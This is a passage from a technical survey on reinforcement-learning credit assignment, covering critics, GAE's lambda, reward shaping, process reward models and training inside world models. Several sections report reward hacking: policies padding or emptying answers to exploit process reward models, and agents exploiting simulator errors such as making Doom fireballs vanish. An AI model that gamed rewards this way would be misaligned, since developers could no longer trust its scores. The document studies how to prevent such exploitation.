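Here *r_t* is the reward for the action taken at step *t*. The last term is a baseline, but the middle term is not, because the next state depends on the action. Suppose a real fix leads to a state worth 0.5 and a cosmetic edit leads to one worth 0.3, but the critic values the state after the cosmetic edit at 0.6. The update then favours the cosmetic edit, and collecting more rollouts does not correct this.

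The trainer can wait longer before relying on the critic. The *n*-step advantage uses *n* observed rewards first:

$$\hat A_t^{(n)}=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}r_{t+n-1}+\gamma^nV(s_{t+n})-V(s_t)$$

The advantage includes any error in the bootstrapped prediction *V*(*s*_{t+n}), multiplied by γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, 99% of the error remains after one step, about 90% after ten and about 37% after 100. Using the full return removes this error, because the only prediction left is the baseline. Language models are usually trained with γ at 1, so the error keeps its full size at every step before the end of the answer.

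Full returns are noisier than one-step estimates. If each reward has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, reward noise gives a one-step estimate a standard deviation of 1 and a 100-step estimate a standard deviation of about 6.6. When the only reward comes at the end, the noise comes from everything the policy happens to do before then.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, average the *n*-step advantages instead of choosing one. A setting λ, from 0 to 1, gives the *n*-step estimate a weight of (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹, and the average simplifies to

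$$\hat A_t^{\text{GAE}}=\sum_{l\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

At λ = 0 this is the one-step estimate, and at λ = 1 it is the full return minus the baseline. For values in between, the critic's prediction *k* steps ahead has weight γᵏλᵏ⁻¹(1 − λ), so λ controls how much the trainer relies on the critic. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than variance, but they found that values of λ below 1 worked well for simulated robots.

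A value that suits a robot can be far too low for a language model. The table shows how much of the final reward reaches the first token of an 8,192-token answer when γ is 1.

| λ | Weight of the final reward at the first token |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | about 10⁻¹⁸³ |
| 0.99 | about 10⁻³⁶ |
| 0.999 | 0.0003 |
| 0.999888 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 |

At 0.99, the critic alone effectively determines the credit for early tokens, even if real tests supply the reward.

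### Critics in language-model training

Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) set λ to 1 in all the main experiments of *Le Critique*, so the critic served only as a baseline. They trained 4-billion-parameter models on reasoning tasks and compared a critic with the group mean that GRPO uses. An ordinary critic did better than the group mean on a mixture of short puzzles, slightly worse on predicting what programs would do, and clearly worse on Sudoku.

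They then gave the critic information that the policy could not see, such as the solved Sudoku grid or the other attempts at the same problem and their rewards. This *privileged* critic did best in every comparison. The extra information does not bias the update, because it does not depend on the response being scored. Another of their methods combines the critic's prediction with the average reward of the other attempts, weighting each by how well it predicted rewards in earlier batches. This method beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks but trailed the group mean on Sudoku.

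They used λ = 1, but it may not be the best value. In a side experiment on the puzzles, with two runs per setting, λ = 0.999888 gave higher rewards. They point out that earlier comparisons often tested 1 against values such as 0.95, which nearly erase the final reward in long answers.

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, looked for the causes of instability. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 maths problems it could already solve, so a sound method should have reached nearly 100%. Training collapsed with PPO's usual limit on each update, even at λ = 1. With a different limit, based on the absolute change in a token's probability, training was stable at λ = 1 but unstable at λ = 0.99.

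The usual check on a critic, *explained variance*, did not reveal the problem. It is 1 when the critic predicts its training target perfectly and 0 when it does no better than a constant. Qi and colleagues saw it approach 1 while training remained unstable. The target was bootstrapped, so it consisted largely of the critic's own earlier predictions. If a critic wrongly predicts 0.5 throughout a 2,000-token answer, then at λ = 0.99 its target for the first token is also almost exactly 0.5, whether the answer is right or wrong.

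Training the critic on the final reward made training more stable, even though the policy's advantages still used λ = 0.99. Keeping the critic's predictions within the possible range of rewards also helped. Finally, Qi and colleagues adjusted λ to the length of the answer, *L*:

$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{0.4\,L}$$

The first token then keeps about 8% of the final reward at any length. With this setting, the model learned faster than with λ = 1 and avoided most of the later decline on new problems seen with λ = 0.99. On a larger set of about 40,000 problems, the full method sampled one answer per problem and beat a group-based method that sampled 16.

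*Start Classifying* (2026) found that λ = 1, where the critic serves only as a baseline, worked best in its experiments, but that the critic's accuracy still mattered. If a half-finished answer has a 10% chance of success and the critic predicts 40%, a success gets an advantage of +0.6 instead of +0.9, and a failure gets −0.4 instead of −0.1. These errors cancel on average in a plain policy gradient, but they may not cancel in practice because PPO limits each update and real batches are finite. A critic that predicted probabilities over a range of possible values, instead of a single number, was better calibrated and raised average accuracy on five sets of competition problems from 15.9% to 18.7%.

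Bootstrapping can also happen when a failure cuts a rollout short, because the standard method uses the critic's prediction for the missing rewards. In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to operate Android phones. They found that assuming the missing rewards were zero instead led to faster learning and a higher final success rate.

Zero was probably a good guess here because Beechey and colleagues chose eight tasks on which the agent rarely succeeded at first. If an agent succeeded 90% of the time, assigning zero after every crash would be a large error and would discourage actions that happened to precede crashes. The experiment supports using a simple pessimistic value while the critic is unreliable. In the same study, a randomly initialised critic made the policy collapse immediately unless the trainer first trained the critic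 alone or set its initial predictions near 0.1.

### Taking the lower of two critics

Some algorithms for robot control give the critic far more influence. They update the policy by shifting its actions in whichever direction raises the critic's estimate, so the policy learns to choose actions that the critic overrates.

Taking the highest of a critic's estimates produces overestimates even when the critic's errors average zero. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and the critic's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates averages 1.54. Bootstrapping passes the excess back to earlier states. If every training target were 0.5 too high, the error could build up to 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50 with a discount factor of 0.99.

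Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, trained two critics and used the lower prediction in the target for both:

$$y=r+\gamma\min\{Q_1(s',a'),\,Q_2(s',a')\}$$

Here *a′* is the policy's action in the next state *s′*, plus a little noise. If one critic overrates the action and the other does not, the error no longer enters the target. This was one of three changes in their algorithm, TD3. They tested its contribution on simulated robots by removing it and keeping the other two.

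| Simulated robot | Average return with the minimum | Average return without it |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 |
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 |

Taking the minimum helped greatly on three robots and made little difference on the fourth, but it biases predictions downward instead of upward. If two critics have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the lower prediction averages 0.56 below the true value. Fujimoto and colleagues accept this bias because the policy tends to avoid underrated actions, so the errors spread less. *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that later experiments confirmed the underestimation. A policy that avoids a good but underrated action also collects little data that could correct the mistake.

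The two critics learn from the same data and targets, so both may overrate the same action, and then taking the minimum does not help. For language models, a second critic would also require a lot of compute.

### Rewarding changes in a score

A learned score can also guide a policy as an extra reward, but rewarding progress is risky. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent on a simulated bicycle earned a reward for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

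Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one kind of extra reward avoids this. Give each state *s* a score Φ(*s*), called its *potential*, and add

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*. This is *potential-based shaping*. The potential can be any function of the state, including a poor learned score. Ng and colleagues also proved that extra rewards of any other form can change the best policy unless the developer makes further assumptions about the task.

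Suppose a rollout passes through states with scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 and then ends in a state with a score of 0. With γ = 1, the two ways of using the scores give these rewards.

| Move | Reward if each raw score is paid | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.2 | +0.7 |
| 0.9 to 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| 0.4 to 0 (end) | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Total | 1.5 | −0.2 |

If the agent returns to the 0.9 state and the 0.4 state once more before finishing, the raw scores add up to 2.8. That detour gains 1.3, more than a typical reward of 1 for completing the task. The shaping rewards still add up to −0.2, because every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. In general,

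$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the final potential is zero, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. Policies don't affect the starting state, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount. This preserves the ranking of all policies, not only the best one, so the shaped and original rewards have no value inversions.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a loop can still contain positive shaping rewards. If the terminal state has a potential of 0, every other state has a potential of −10, and γ is 0.99, an agent that stands still receives a shaping reward of +0.1 per step. Over an infinite number of steps, the discounted total is 10. An agent that ends the task immediately receives the same 10 in one step, so looping gains nothing.

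From any step *t* onwards, the shaping rewards add −Φ(*s_t*) to the return, as a baseline does. Schulman and colleagues use this connection to explain λ. The one-step term δ is the shaped reward with the critic as the potential, and λ discounts later shaped rewards more steeply. When λ is below 1, the intermediate scores no longer cancel. At λ = 0.9, the rollout in the table gets an advantage of −0.07 if it earns no real reward, while a failed rollout with scores of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 gets −0.18. Both would get −0.2 at λ = 1, so the difference comes from the critic's high score in the middle of the first rollout.

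### Using a language model's scores as potentials

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, apply the method to an agent guided by a language model. The language model divides a task into subgoals and scores, from 0 to 1, how close the agent is to completing the current one. The potential is a multiple of this score. They argue that the scores can then be arbitrarily wrong without changing the best policy.

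The published algorithm does not fully meet the condition for this guarantee. It scores the states before and after a move against the old subgoal, even when the move completes that subgoal. Suppose the agent completes a subgoal and the language model gives the new state a score of 1 for the old subgoal and 0.1 for the next one. The agent receives credit for the score of 1, but the following step subtracts only 0.1. Most of the credit never cancels, so the agent gains from passing through more subgoals. Scoring the new state against the new subgoal would restore the cancellation.

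They also tested the theorem on a task with three states, using potentials up to 20 times as large as the real rewards, and the best policy stayed the same. But at least one test gave the final state a potential of 1, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that tasks of finite length need a final potential of zero. In the three-state task, finishing earns 0.9 after discounting and staying put forever earns −1. A final potential of −10 would lower the return from finishing by 8.1, to −7.2, and leave the return from staying unchanged, so the best policy would be never to finish.

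*Length Value Model* (2026), which proposes using predicted answer length as a potential, states that the guarantee also requires the shaping term to use the same discount factor as the return, and that the potential should preferably stay fixed during training. Theory allows the potential to change, but each state's score must still cancel. If the trainer adds a state's score when the agent arrives and subtracts an updated score when it leaves, the difference remains in the return.

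Shaping also has no effect on whole-answer rewards under GRPO. All attempts at a problem start from the same prompt, so shaping adds the same constant to each attempt's total reward, and subtracting the group mean removes it. Shaping matters only if the trainer credits individual steps. *TACO* (2026), which trains tool-using language models, rewards changes in the quality of a trial answer during a rollout. Because it combines these rewards with GRPO's normalisation, it presents shaping theory as "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee".

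### The same best policy, but not the same training run

Shaping preserves the ranking of policies but does not guarantee that training will find a good one. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect on several learning algorithms as adding the potential to their initial value estimates. If the potential overrates a dead end by 5, the agent in effect starts with an estimate that is 5 too high. It has to explore the dead end until experience corrects the estimate, and a short training run may end before then.

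The equivalence holds exactly for agents that store a separate value for each state and action. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* cautions against assuming that it holds for neural networks. A good potential can speed up learning considerably. If the potential equals the best achievable return from each state, the best achievable return in the shaped task is zero everywhere, which Klassen notes would make learning easy. Hounwanou and colleagues do not claim that their scores speed up learning.

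### Why adding up step scores invites exploitation

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. If the trainer adds up these scores, the policy can increase its reward by writing more steps. At 0.9 per correct step, a three-step solution gets 2.7 and the same solution split into 12 steps gets 10.8, so a reward of 1 for the right answer matters little. When a step's score predicts whether the solution will succeed, adding the scores counts the same expected success many times.

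Averaging the step scores does not remove the incentive to add steps, because a policy can raise the average by adding easy ones. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that the number of steps kept growing when the average step score made up 40% of the reward and a verdict on the whole solution made up 60%. Another way of combining the scores led the policy to write one-step solutions.

*Stop Summation* (2025) traces a similar collapse to a faulty baseline. At every step, the trainer subtracted the average step score of other answers. If that average is 0.3, a one-step answer with a total score of 0.6 ends up with +0.3, while a three-step answer with the same total ends up with −0.3. The total subtracted depends on how many steps the policy chooses to write, so the proof that baselines are harmless does not apply. The policy learned to put everything into a single very long step. In another case, it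 produced empty answers or irrelevant ones such as "Thank you."

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes policies that learned to exploit process reward models. One reward model scored nearly empty answers at about 0.65, so policies learned to write almost nothing. Under another, a 7-billion-parameter policy wrote one correct step and stopped. Adding a reward for verified correct answers on 10% of the data did not consistently delay the exploitation or improve the final result, though a larger share might have worked better.

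Potential-based shaping would remove the gain from both padding and near-empty answers. Every answer to a problem would receive the same total from the process reward model, so their rewards would differ only through the check on the final answer. Without that check, all answers to the problem would have the same total reward, and training would not favor correct ones.

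## Choosing how far to train inside a world model

A world model's errors can do more damage than a critic's, because the policy may learn from events that could never happen. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) reports this problem in a scenario from the video game Doom, where monsters across a room shoot fireballs and the score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 rounds of random play, trained a world model to predict the next frame and whether the agent dies, and then trained the agent entirely inside that model.

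In early experiments, the agent found movements that stopped the simulated monsters from firing during some rollouts. If a fireball started to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving. Neither trick works in the real game. The agent had access to the world model's internal state, which made such tricks easier to find.

Ha and Schmidhuber responded by making the simulation less predictable. A *temperature* setting controls how randomly the world model picks the next frame.

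| Temperature | Steps survived in the world model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The two policies with nearly perfect simulated scores did slightly worse in the real game than an agent acting at random, which survived 210 steps. At the lowest temperature, the agent didn't need a trick to avoid fireballs, since the world model never produced one whatever the agent did. At 1.15, the policy comfortably passed the 750 steps that count as solving the task, without having trained in the real game. But a developer who chose the temperature by simulated score would have picked 0.10, the worst setting in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber found the best one by playing 100 real rounds at each temperature.

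### How errors compound

A world model usually predicts one step at a time, starting each prediction from the previous one. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based world models, cites single-step accuracy of about 99% on two structured text environments. At that accuracy, if errors were independent, 90% of 10-step rollouts would have no errors, compared with 61% of 50-step rollouts and 37% of 100-step rollouts.

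A world model's errors are rarely independent, because after a mistake it continues from a state that may not exist in the real environment, where its training data is a poor guide to what happens next. Some mistakes fade. For example, a simulated ball that starts on the wrong side of a bowl still rolls to the bottom. Others persist, and training reinforces any action that leads to an error that raises the predicted reward.

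### A safe horizon

Planning over fewer steps limits the damage. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, which proved that value inversions are almost unavoidable, also calculates how short the horizon must be to rule out large ones. The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and uses three quantities:

- The *model error* δ compares the probabilities that the real environment and the world model give to the next state. For each state and action, take the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of next states. δ is the highest such value over all states and actions.
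- The *tolerance* ε is the largest inversion the developer will accept. An inversion exceeds ε if the world model prefers one policy by more than ε while the real environment prefers the other by more than ε.
- The *effective horizon* is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. It equals the return from earning 1 at every step forever, which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

No inversion exceeds ε, on any set of policies, if the effective horizon is at most

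$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

The proof starts from a known result, the *simulation lemma*. In its tightest form, it states that a policy's real and simulated returns differ by at most

$$B=h-\frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}$$

where *h* is the effective horizon. Suppose an inversion exceeds ε. Adding its two inequalities shows that the gaps between real and simulated return for the two policies add up to more than 2ε, so at least one gap exceeds ε. That is impossible if *B* is at most ε. Setting *B* equal to ε and solving for *h* gives the formula.

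A two-state example reaches the limit exactly. One state gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other gives no reward and has no exit. In the real environment, action A is safe and action B leads to the dead end 1% of the time, but the world model swaps the two actions. At γ = 0.99, always choosing B has a value of 100 in the world model and about 50 in reality.

With ε = 1, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ.

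| Model error δ | Longest safe effective horizon | Matching discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 0.91 |
| 0.001 | about 33 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 0.99 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the model error must therefore be near 0.0001. This requirement is strict partly because the tolerance ε stays fixed while the maximum return grows with γ. At γ = 0.99 the return can reach 100, so ε = 1 is 1% of the maximum. A developer who accepts inversions of up to 10% of the maximum needs a model error of about 0.001. With γ = 1, the usual setting for language models, the effective horizon is infinite and the theorem provides no guarantee.

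The bound can be far too pessimistic in practice, because δ depends only on the worst state and action. If an environment is deterministic and the world model is confidently wrong about one action in one state, δ is 1 and the safe horizon at ε = 1 drops to 2, even if no sensible policy ever reaches that state. The bound also assumes that errors occur at every step and that the policy can never recover from them.

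Two examples in the paper, each with three states and γ = 0.9, show how far the theorem's limit can be from the largest actual inversion. With a model error δ of 0.81, the largest actual inversion was 0.66, but the theorem could only rule out inversions above 8.79. With a smaller error of 0.64, the largest actual inversion was 4.35 and the theorem's limit was 8.52. Returns in these examples cannot exceed 10, so the theorem ruled out very little. δ also did not predict which world model was more exploitable. The theorem is more useful as a guide to the trade-off between horizon and model error. For a fixed tolerance, halving the horizon allows roughly four times the error.

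### Separating reward errors from dynamics errors

A world model that also predicts rewards can be wrong about what happens next or about how good it is. Timor and colleagues bound the effect of each on a policy's return, for environments without randomness:

$$|J-\hat J|\le\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma L_r(1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\,\big(1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)\big)}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$$

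Here *J* and *Ĵ* are the real and simulated returns, ε_rew is the largest error in a predicted reward, and ε_dyn is the largest distance between a predicted next state and the true one. The three *L*s are the most that the next state (*L_f*), the reward (*L_r*) and the policy's action (*L_π*) can change per unit of change in their inputs.

Reward and dynamics errors both add up over the horizon, but only dynamics errors shift the states from which later predictions start. With γ = 0.9, *L_r* = 1 and *L_π* = 0.2, each unit of reward error can change the return by 10. Each unit of dynamics error can change it by 23 if *L_f* is 0.5, and by 79 if *L_f* is 0.8.

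The bound applies only if γ*L_f*(1 + *L_π*) is below 1. At γ = 0.99, a small difference between two states may therefore grow by at most about 1% per step. A robot about to lose its balance breaks this condition, and so does a program in which one changed character alters the whole output.

Timor and colleagues tested the bound on 525 simulated problems that met its conditions, and it held every time but was usually very loose. The median ratio of the bound to the actual error was about 65 overall, 29 on one group of control problems and 286 on a synthetic group. A developer can't correct for this by dividing the bound by 65, because in each group the actual error on at least one problem was within 0.1% of the bound.

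The split is more useful for deciding which data to buy. Timor and colleagues derive the best ratio of recorded transitions to reward labels. This ratio rises with the sensitivity of the return to dynamics errors and with the price of a label relative to a transition. In the example with *L_f* = 0.8, suppose both errors shrink equally fast with more data and end up the same size, and a label costs five times as much as a transition. The formula then gives about 40 transitions per label. Because it uses the same worst-case sensitivities as the bound, the formula probably overstates how many transitions are needed.

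### Short rollouts from real states

A simulated rollout can start partway through a task. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) proposed *model-based policy optimization* (MBPO), which starts simulated rollouts from states the policy has visited in the real environment. The trainer stores every step the policy takes there and periodically refits the world model to all the stored data. It then picks stored states at random, runs the current policy for *k* steps from each one inside the world model, and updates the policy on the results. Every simulated state is therefore at most *k* predictions away from a real one, however long the task is.

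Their theory at first gave no reason to use a world model. For full simulated rollouts with γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and a model error of 0.01, their bound allowed the real return to fall 198 below the simulated one, although the return can't exceed 100. For short rollouts, the bound gave *k* = 0 as the best length.

The bound was this pessimistic because it assumed that the world model becomes much less accurate as soon as the policy changes. Janner and colleagues measured the effect instead. Model error did rise as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data, but it rose more slowly when the model had more data. A revised bound uses the model's error under the current policy, ε_m′, and the distance between the current policy and the data-collecting one, ε_π. Extending the simulated rollout beyond *k* steps improves this bound as long as

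$$\gamma^k>\frac{\varepsilon_{m'}}{\varepsilon_\pi}$$

The inequality trades off the error from real states collected by an outdated policy against the error from states simulated by an imperfect model. If the model's error is at least as large as the change in the policy, the best rollout length is zero. At γ = 0.99, the best length is 11 steps if the model's error is 90% of the policy change, and 69 steps if it is half.

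Janner and colleagues tested several rollout lengths on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose task lasts 1,000 steps. The best schedule they found started at one step and grew to 15 during training. Using one-step rollouts throughout retained much of the benefit. The world model was fairly accurate over 200 steps, but training on rollouts of that length worked less well, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning. On another simulated robot, Ant, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to match what a standard method without a world model achieved in 3 million.

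They also checked for exploitation by running a trained Hopper policy in both the world model and the real environment. The two returns were highly correlated, and across all the robots the world models tended to underestimate the real return. ("Real" here means the physics simulator that defines the task, so these results do not cover the further gap between a simulator and a physical robot.)

Another option is to include real steps in the data that updates the policy. Timor and colleagues trace this to Dyna, a 1990 design that alternates between real and simulated steps. Adding real steps reduces the world model's bias only in proportion to their share of the data. If 90% of the steps in every batch are simulated, about 90% of the bias in the update remains, however large the batch. Real steps help most when they cover situations the world model gets wrong, but a random sample may contain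 few of those.

### Stopping a rollout when errors build up

A fixed rollout length is too short where the world model is accurate and too long where it is not. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) introduces Infoprop, a method that varies the length. Infoprop trains several world models on the same data and treats disagreement between them as a sign of missing data. It uses this disagreement to calculate how much information about the true next state each prediction loses.

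Infoprop ends a rollout when a single prediction loses more information than 99% of the world model's predictions on real recorded steps, or when the rollout's total loss exceeds 100 times that of a very precise prediction (one at the 1st percentile). The limit on the total catches rollouts in which every step stays under the per-step limit but small errors add up. The trainer recalculates both thresholds each time it refits the world model, so rollouts can lengthen as the model improves.

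On Hopper, this allowed rollouts of up to 100 steps that still resembled real data, while the MBPO schedule used 11 steps at the same stage and its states spread much more widely. Infoprop learned faster than MBPO and reached higher final returns on several simulated robots. It was unstable on a simulated humanoid, so better simulated data did not guarantee better training. Frauenknecht and colleagues think the critic probably overfitted.

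The stopping rules also assume that the world models share no bias in the region where the policy uses them. If they all omit fireballs, for example, the omission causes no disagreement and the rollout continues.

### Returning to the environment

Both methods keep collecting real data during training, which can correct errors in the world model that the agent has learned to exploit. An agent that has learned to suppress simulated fireballs, for example, will get hit when it plays the real game. Refitting the world model on a recording of that play can remove the error. Ha and Schmidhuber did not need to do this for their simple tasks, where random play covered most situations. For harder tasks, they recommend repeatedly playing in the real environment, retraining the world model and training the policy inside it.

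*World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) argues for this loop in areas where actions are slow or expensive. In machine-learning engineering, for example, one action may be a training run that takes days. Yang proposes that agents do most of their training in a world model and occasionally act in the real world, to test the policy and collect data that improves both the agent and the world model.

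Yang also suggests using the world model as a quick test before deployment. In the Doom results, however, the policies with the highest simulated scores did worst in the real game, so relying on this test is risky. The test is more credible if it uses a different world model from the one used for training, although two models fitted to the same recordings may be inaccurate in the same situations.

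Measurements by Janner and colleagues suggest deciding when to return to the real environment based on how much the policy has changed, rather than after a fixed number of updates. They also suggest returning more often early on, when the world model has little data.

### Agents trained entirely inside a simulator

Some recent systems do all their reinforcement learning in a world model, which appears to contradict the advice to keep simulated rollouts short. Their success depends on the real data used beforehand and on how each rollout begins.

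In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained an agent called Dreamer 4 to find diamonds in Minecraft, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Unlike the earlier version in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), Dreamer 4 never played the game during training. A fixed set of recordings supplied the video, actions and rewards. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds from recorded data alone, and it used a hundredth as much data as an earlier offline agent that had failed to find any.

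With a discount factor of 0.997, Dreamer 4 has an effective horizon of about 333. At ε = 1, the safe-horizon theorem would require a model error below 0.00001 in every situation, which is implausible for a model that generates video. But the training has several limits built in:

- Every imagined rollout starts from a recorded moment of real play. It covers only part of the task, and a critic estimates the rewards that come later.
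- A KL penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen copy that imitates the recorded players.
- The update uses only whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, not by how much, so a wildly inflated reward has no more pull than a modest one.

Dreamer 4 therefore trains for a long time in its world model, but each rollout stays close to real play. This is compatible with MBPO's results, because the number of updates in a simulator and the length of each rollout are separate choices. However, Dreamer 4 could not discover and correct an exploit during training, because the recordings were fixed and the world model stayed frozen while the policy learned.

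Language-model agents can train in a text-based simulator. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2025) describes DreamGym, in which a language model predicts what a website or tool would show after each action and decides whether the agent has completed the task. It also invents new tasks that are hard for the current agent. The real data comes from public recordings of agents at work, such as those behind the WebArena leaderboard, which ranks agents on web-browsing tasks. The simulator learned from these recordings and also looks up similar past steps for each prediction.

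On WebArena, agents trained in DreamGym did more than 30% better than all the alternatives tested. In environments where ordinary reinforcement learning was feasible but expensive, they matched agents trained on real interactions. When Chen and colleagues trained agents in the simulator first and then in the real environment, the agents performed over 40% better than those trained in the real environment from scratch, with less than a tenth of the real data. The simulator learned from leaderboard recordings, which are attempts at WebArena's own tasks, so it may have simulated those websites unusually well. The gains would probably be smaller on a site without recordings.

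*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) most directly challenges the view that real environments are always better. Its method, Simia-RL, replaces office software with a prompted language model. The prompt contains the permitted actions and the task's own test data. A model given another prompt judges whether the agent has finished the task, and this verdict is the reward. Li and colleagues note that the wider Simia project generated more than 90,000 artificial transitions from a small number of example recordings.

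On OfficeBench, a benchmark of office tasks, the agent's score rose from about 57.8 to 64.7 on tasks that need two applications and from 27.3 to 34.5 on tasks that need three. On the three-application tasks, it scored higher throughout training than an agent trained in the real environment. On τ²-Bench, training in the simulator helped only slightly.

Training in a simulator could work better than training in the real environment because the simulator's feedback is more useful. Real software may return an unhelpful error code where a language model would describe what went wrong, and a model's verdict may reward useful attempts that would fail a strict check. These explanations are speculative, and the advantage appeared on one group of tasks in one benchmark. The result is still evidence against requiring every training step to come from the real environment. The advantage was measured by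 benchmark scores rather than the simulator's own verdicts. Without such an outside measure, nobody could have distinguished it from exploitation of the simulator.

### How accurate language-model simulators are

These results do not require an accurate simulator, and Chen and colleagues argue that useful training experience need not be perfectly realistic. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measures how accurate such simulators are, using 400 steps from 167 software environments, such as a system for managing mutual funds. The simulator is given the complete current state, the agent's action and the program code that the action would run. It must predict the message the agent would receive and every change to the stored data. The correct answers come from a real program.

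Liu, Hui and colleagues tested seven large models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without extended reasoning. When an action changed nothing, the models predicted the resulting state correctly at least 99% of the time. When an action changed something, they were right 10% to 23% of the time. Accuracy fell as the number of changes grew. It was 36% to 72% for one change and at most 4% for five.

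The agent could not see many of these errors. For four of the models, when an action made three or more changes and the predicted state was wrong, the message was still exactly right 50% to 64% of the time. Suppose an agent transfers money, and the simulator correctly reports success but does not reduce the balance. The agent can spend the same money again, and a policy trained in the simulator may learn to do so.

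The test is stricter than training because it counts a prediction as wrong if any field differs, including timestamps that nobody could predict and that rarely matter to the agent. But it is also easier, because it gives the simulator the true state before every step. In a full rollout, the simulator usually has to reconstruct the state from the conversation so far, so earlier mistakes carry over. Newer models, or the same ones with extended reasoning, may do better.

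Training a simulator for the task helped a little. A model with 4 billion parameters trained this way got 45.3% of all states right, compared with 42.3% for the best large model, but it also scored near zero when an action made five or more changes. The 99% accuracy that Li and colleagues cite came from structured text environments and simulators trained on tens of thousands of recordings, so a developer can't assume that accuracy in one environment carries over to another.

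Ordinary software can handle the part of the simulation that language models do worst, as the file system did in Sun and colleagues' coding environment. A simulated bank could keep its balances in a real database and use a language model only for the customer's replies. An error in a reply could still mislead the agent, but it could not directly change a balance.

### States the simulator has never seen

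A simulator's average accuracy on recorded data can be a poor guide to its behavior later in training. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that the recorded agents never did, such as a later stage of a game or an unusual sequence of commands. The world model still produces a plausible next state there, but has less data to support it. Dreamer 4 reduces this drift by keeping the policy close to the recorded players' behavior, which also limits how far it can improve on them. DreamGym, by contrast, invents harder tasks, and its store of past experience increasingly fills with the simulator's own output, so a mistake that enters the store can become an example for later predictions.

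Offline methods such as MOPO and MOReL discourage the policy from entering situations where the world model is uncertain. A developer who can still reach the real environment can check more directly by running the current policy in both the environment and the world model and comparing the returns, as Janner and colleagues did for Hopper. Replaying old recordings in the world model requires no new runs in the real environment, but it tests only the actions that earlier policies took. If the simulated return keeps rising while the real return does not, the developer should shorten the rollouts or refit the world model on the new recordings before training continues.

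## Estimating uncertainty and acting on it

KL budgets, score caps and rollout limits restrain a policy even where the learned component is accurate. If developers knew where a component lacked data, they could tighten the limits there and loosen them elsewhere. They would need an uncertainty estimate that is high wherever the policy can find errors.

### Noise and missing data

A score can be uncertain because the data are noisy or because the model lacks knowledge. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind *aleatoric* uncertainty and the second *epistemic* uncertainty, which shrinks with more data.

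Suppose 1,000 reviewers examine a patch and 750 approve it. The next reviewer's verdict is still hard to predict, but the true approval rate is very probably within 3 points of 75%. If only four reviewers examine it and three approve, the best estimate is again 75%, but the true rate could easily be 40% or 95%. Individual verdicts are about equally noisy in both cases, but the epistemic uncertainty is much larger in the second.

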